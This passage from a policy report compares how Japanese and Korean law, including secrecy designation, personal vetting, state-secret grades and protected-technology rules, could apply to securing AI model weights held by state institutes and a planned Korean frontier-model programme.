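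Few of the institutes' models would meet these conditions. LLM-jp's published models do not meet them because they are public. NICT's 208-billion-parameter model appears to be unpublished, but it deals with Japanese language and culture rather than the power grid. A model that an institute trained on the weaknesses of grid control systems, or one that contained designated information from its training data, would be a much better candidate.

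An institute can't designate its own weights, because only ministers have that power. A ministry could instead approve an institute's security and then contract it to do research that the ministry expects to produce designated information. This suits a new project better than an existing model, because the ministry can decide before training starts who may take part and which machines to use.

The law adds personal vetting, which the Common Standards do not require. With the person's consent, the Cabinet Office checks for links to espionage or terrorism and reviews their criminal record, past mishandling of information, drug use, mental health, drinking and finances. It also asks for the names and nationalities of close family members. A clearance lasts ten years. Someone who leaks designated information can go to prison for up to five years. An older law, from 2013, covers secrets about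 defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism, and allows sentences of up to ten years.

Like ETRI's background checks, vetting can miss people who turn dishonest after they pass. The prison sentence may deter some of them, but it does not stop a foreign officer who never enters Japan. An institute would still need narrow interfaces and approval from a second person, neither of which the law requires for model weights.

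The main practical difficulty is that ABCI and Fugaku serve many outside users. An institute could hardly run a designated model beside a company's chatbot and a university's climate simulation, so it would need separate machines, which could cost more than the vetting programme. Some scientists will also refuse to answer questions about their health and relatives. The law forbids employers from using a refusal for other purposes, such as deciding a promotion, but anyone who refuses still can't join the project.

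### Korea's secrets and protected technologies

A presidential decree on security sets three grades of state secret in Korea. Grade I covers information whose leak could lead to war or a break in diplomatic relations, or endanger defence plans and vital defence technology. Grade II covers information that could do considerable harm to national security if leaked, and Grade III covers information that could do lesser harm. People who handle secrets need authorisation and a background check, and their institute needs restricted areas and NIS-approved encryption. N2SF puts secrets in its top data grade, so weights classified as secret would have to be kept on an isolated system.

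A state institute can legally treat weights as secret if leaking them would damage national security. KONI and the published versions of Eagle clearly don't qualify, but a model trained on military communications might. Under N2SF, however, one secret model could raise the grade of a shared supercomputer and force it offline. KISTI would then have to move the model or turn away most of the supercomputer's users.

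Under the law on protecting industrial technology, by contrast, the industry ministry keeps a list of "national core technologies", such as advanced methods for making memory chips. Companies and institutes that hold one must set up protected areas and control the staff who work with it. They need government approval to export one developed with state money. Leaking a core technology abroad carries at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won.

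These rules would cover the companies that hold Korea's largest models, whereas the state-secret rules mostly don't. They apply only to listed technologies, so the ministry would have to add an entry that clearly covered the model or the method behind it. The protection is also weaker in one important respect, because the law relies more on punishment and export control than on isolated networks. If publishing the weights of a listed model counted as an export, a company might need permission to put it on Hugging Face, which would conflict with how most Korean developers now work.

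A ministry can also classify a publicly funded research project as a "security project". The institution then has to restrict access, get approval before foreigners take part, and review results before publishing them. This classification is less burdensome than state secrecy and can apply to companies and universities that receive the funding. It would be a sensible choice for an unreleased security model, though the rules cover how research is conducted and may contain little that applies to a model already in use.

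#### The frontier programme

The most important Korean weights don't exist yet. The government plans to spend 4.7 trillion won on a separate programme for frontier models, starting in March 2027. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (Ahn, 2026) reports that vice minister Ryu Je-myung described such a model as an asset for national security and strategy. Ryu also said that Korea could realistically aim to approach China's leading models, including open ones. If the finished model is no better than one a rival can download, stealing it would bring little general benefit. But the science minister wants the programme to help Korea respond to cyber threats, so the model may need protection because of its hacking ability, even if its other abilities don't justify it.

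Nobody has decided who will own the weights. Seo (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, reports that the government first considered giving the work to the two finalists of the sovereign programme. It dropped that idea because raising each developer's allocation from about 1,000 AI chips to more than 10,000 might look like favouritism. The ministry now plans an open call and has not decided whether to set up a special company. It has also switched from a grant to an equity investment, and expects about 11 trillion won from private investors.

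That switch could affect security because the rules for publicly funded research apply to grants and research contracts, and may not cover a company in which the state merely holds shares. The NIS might not supervise such a company either. The government could write security conditions into the investment agreement, including who may copy the weights and whether foreign shareholders can inspect them. It hasn't yet decided whether to allow foreign investment. It would have much more power to negotiate these conditions before it invests than afterwards.

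### Proposals for weights

None of the three governments appears to have publicly proposed classifying model weights as such, or writing a security standard for the weights that state institutes hold, though a ministry could be working on one in private. Ryu's description of a frontier model as a strategic asset is the closest to an official position, but it creates no legal duty. The NIS's compulsory AI playbook, due in December 2026, may come closer to such a standard.

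American and British guidance is more specific to AI but mostly voluntary. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) adds AI tasks, such as protecting weights from unauthorised access and changes, to an existing guide for software developers. NIST wrote it to support an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, though the government meant it to contribute to a European baseline standard. The code covers risks such as poisoned training data and instructions hidden in text that a model reads.

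A standard for model weights could cover models that need more protection than ordinary research data but less than state secrets. At present an institute with a moderately dangerous model can leave it on a shared cluster or accept the full burden of classification. Middle grades exist, such as OFFICIAL: Sensitive in Australia or grade S under N2SF, but officials wrote them for documents and databases. A rule for weights could limit the number of copies, restrict outgoing data in hardware and require a second person's approval, while still letting foreign scientists use the model through an interface.

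The hard part of a stronger rule is deciding which models it should cover. A size threshold would be easy to measure, but it would cover NICT's model of Japanese culture and miss a small model that was very good at breaking into networks. Tests of dangerous abilities would be a better trigger, and each country has a public AI safety institute that could help run them. Korea's is part of ETRI, so it would need outside help to judge ETRI's own models. Whatever the trigger, the secrecy rules should lapse when the developer publishes the weights, and only the integrity checks should continue.
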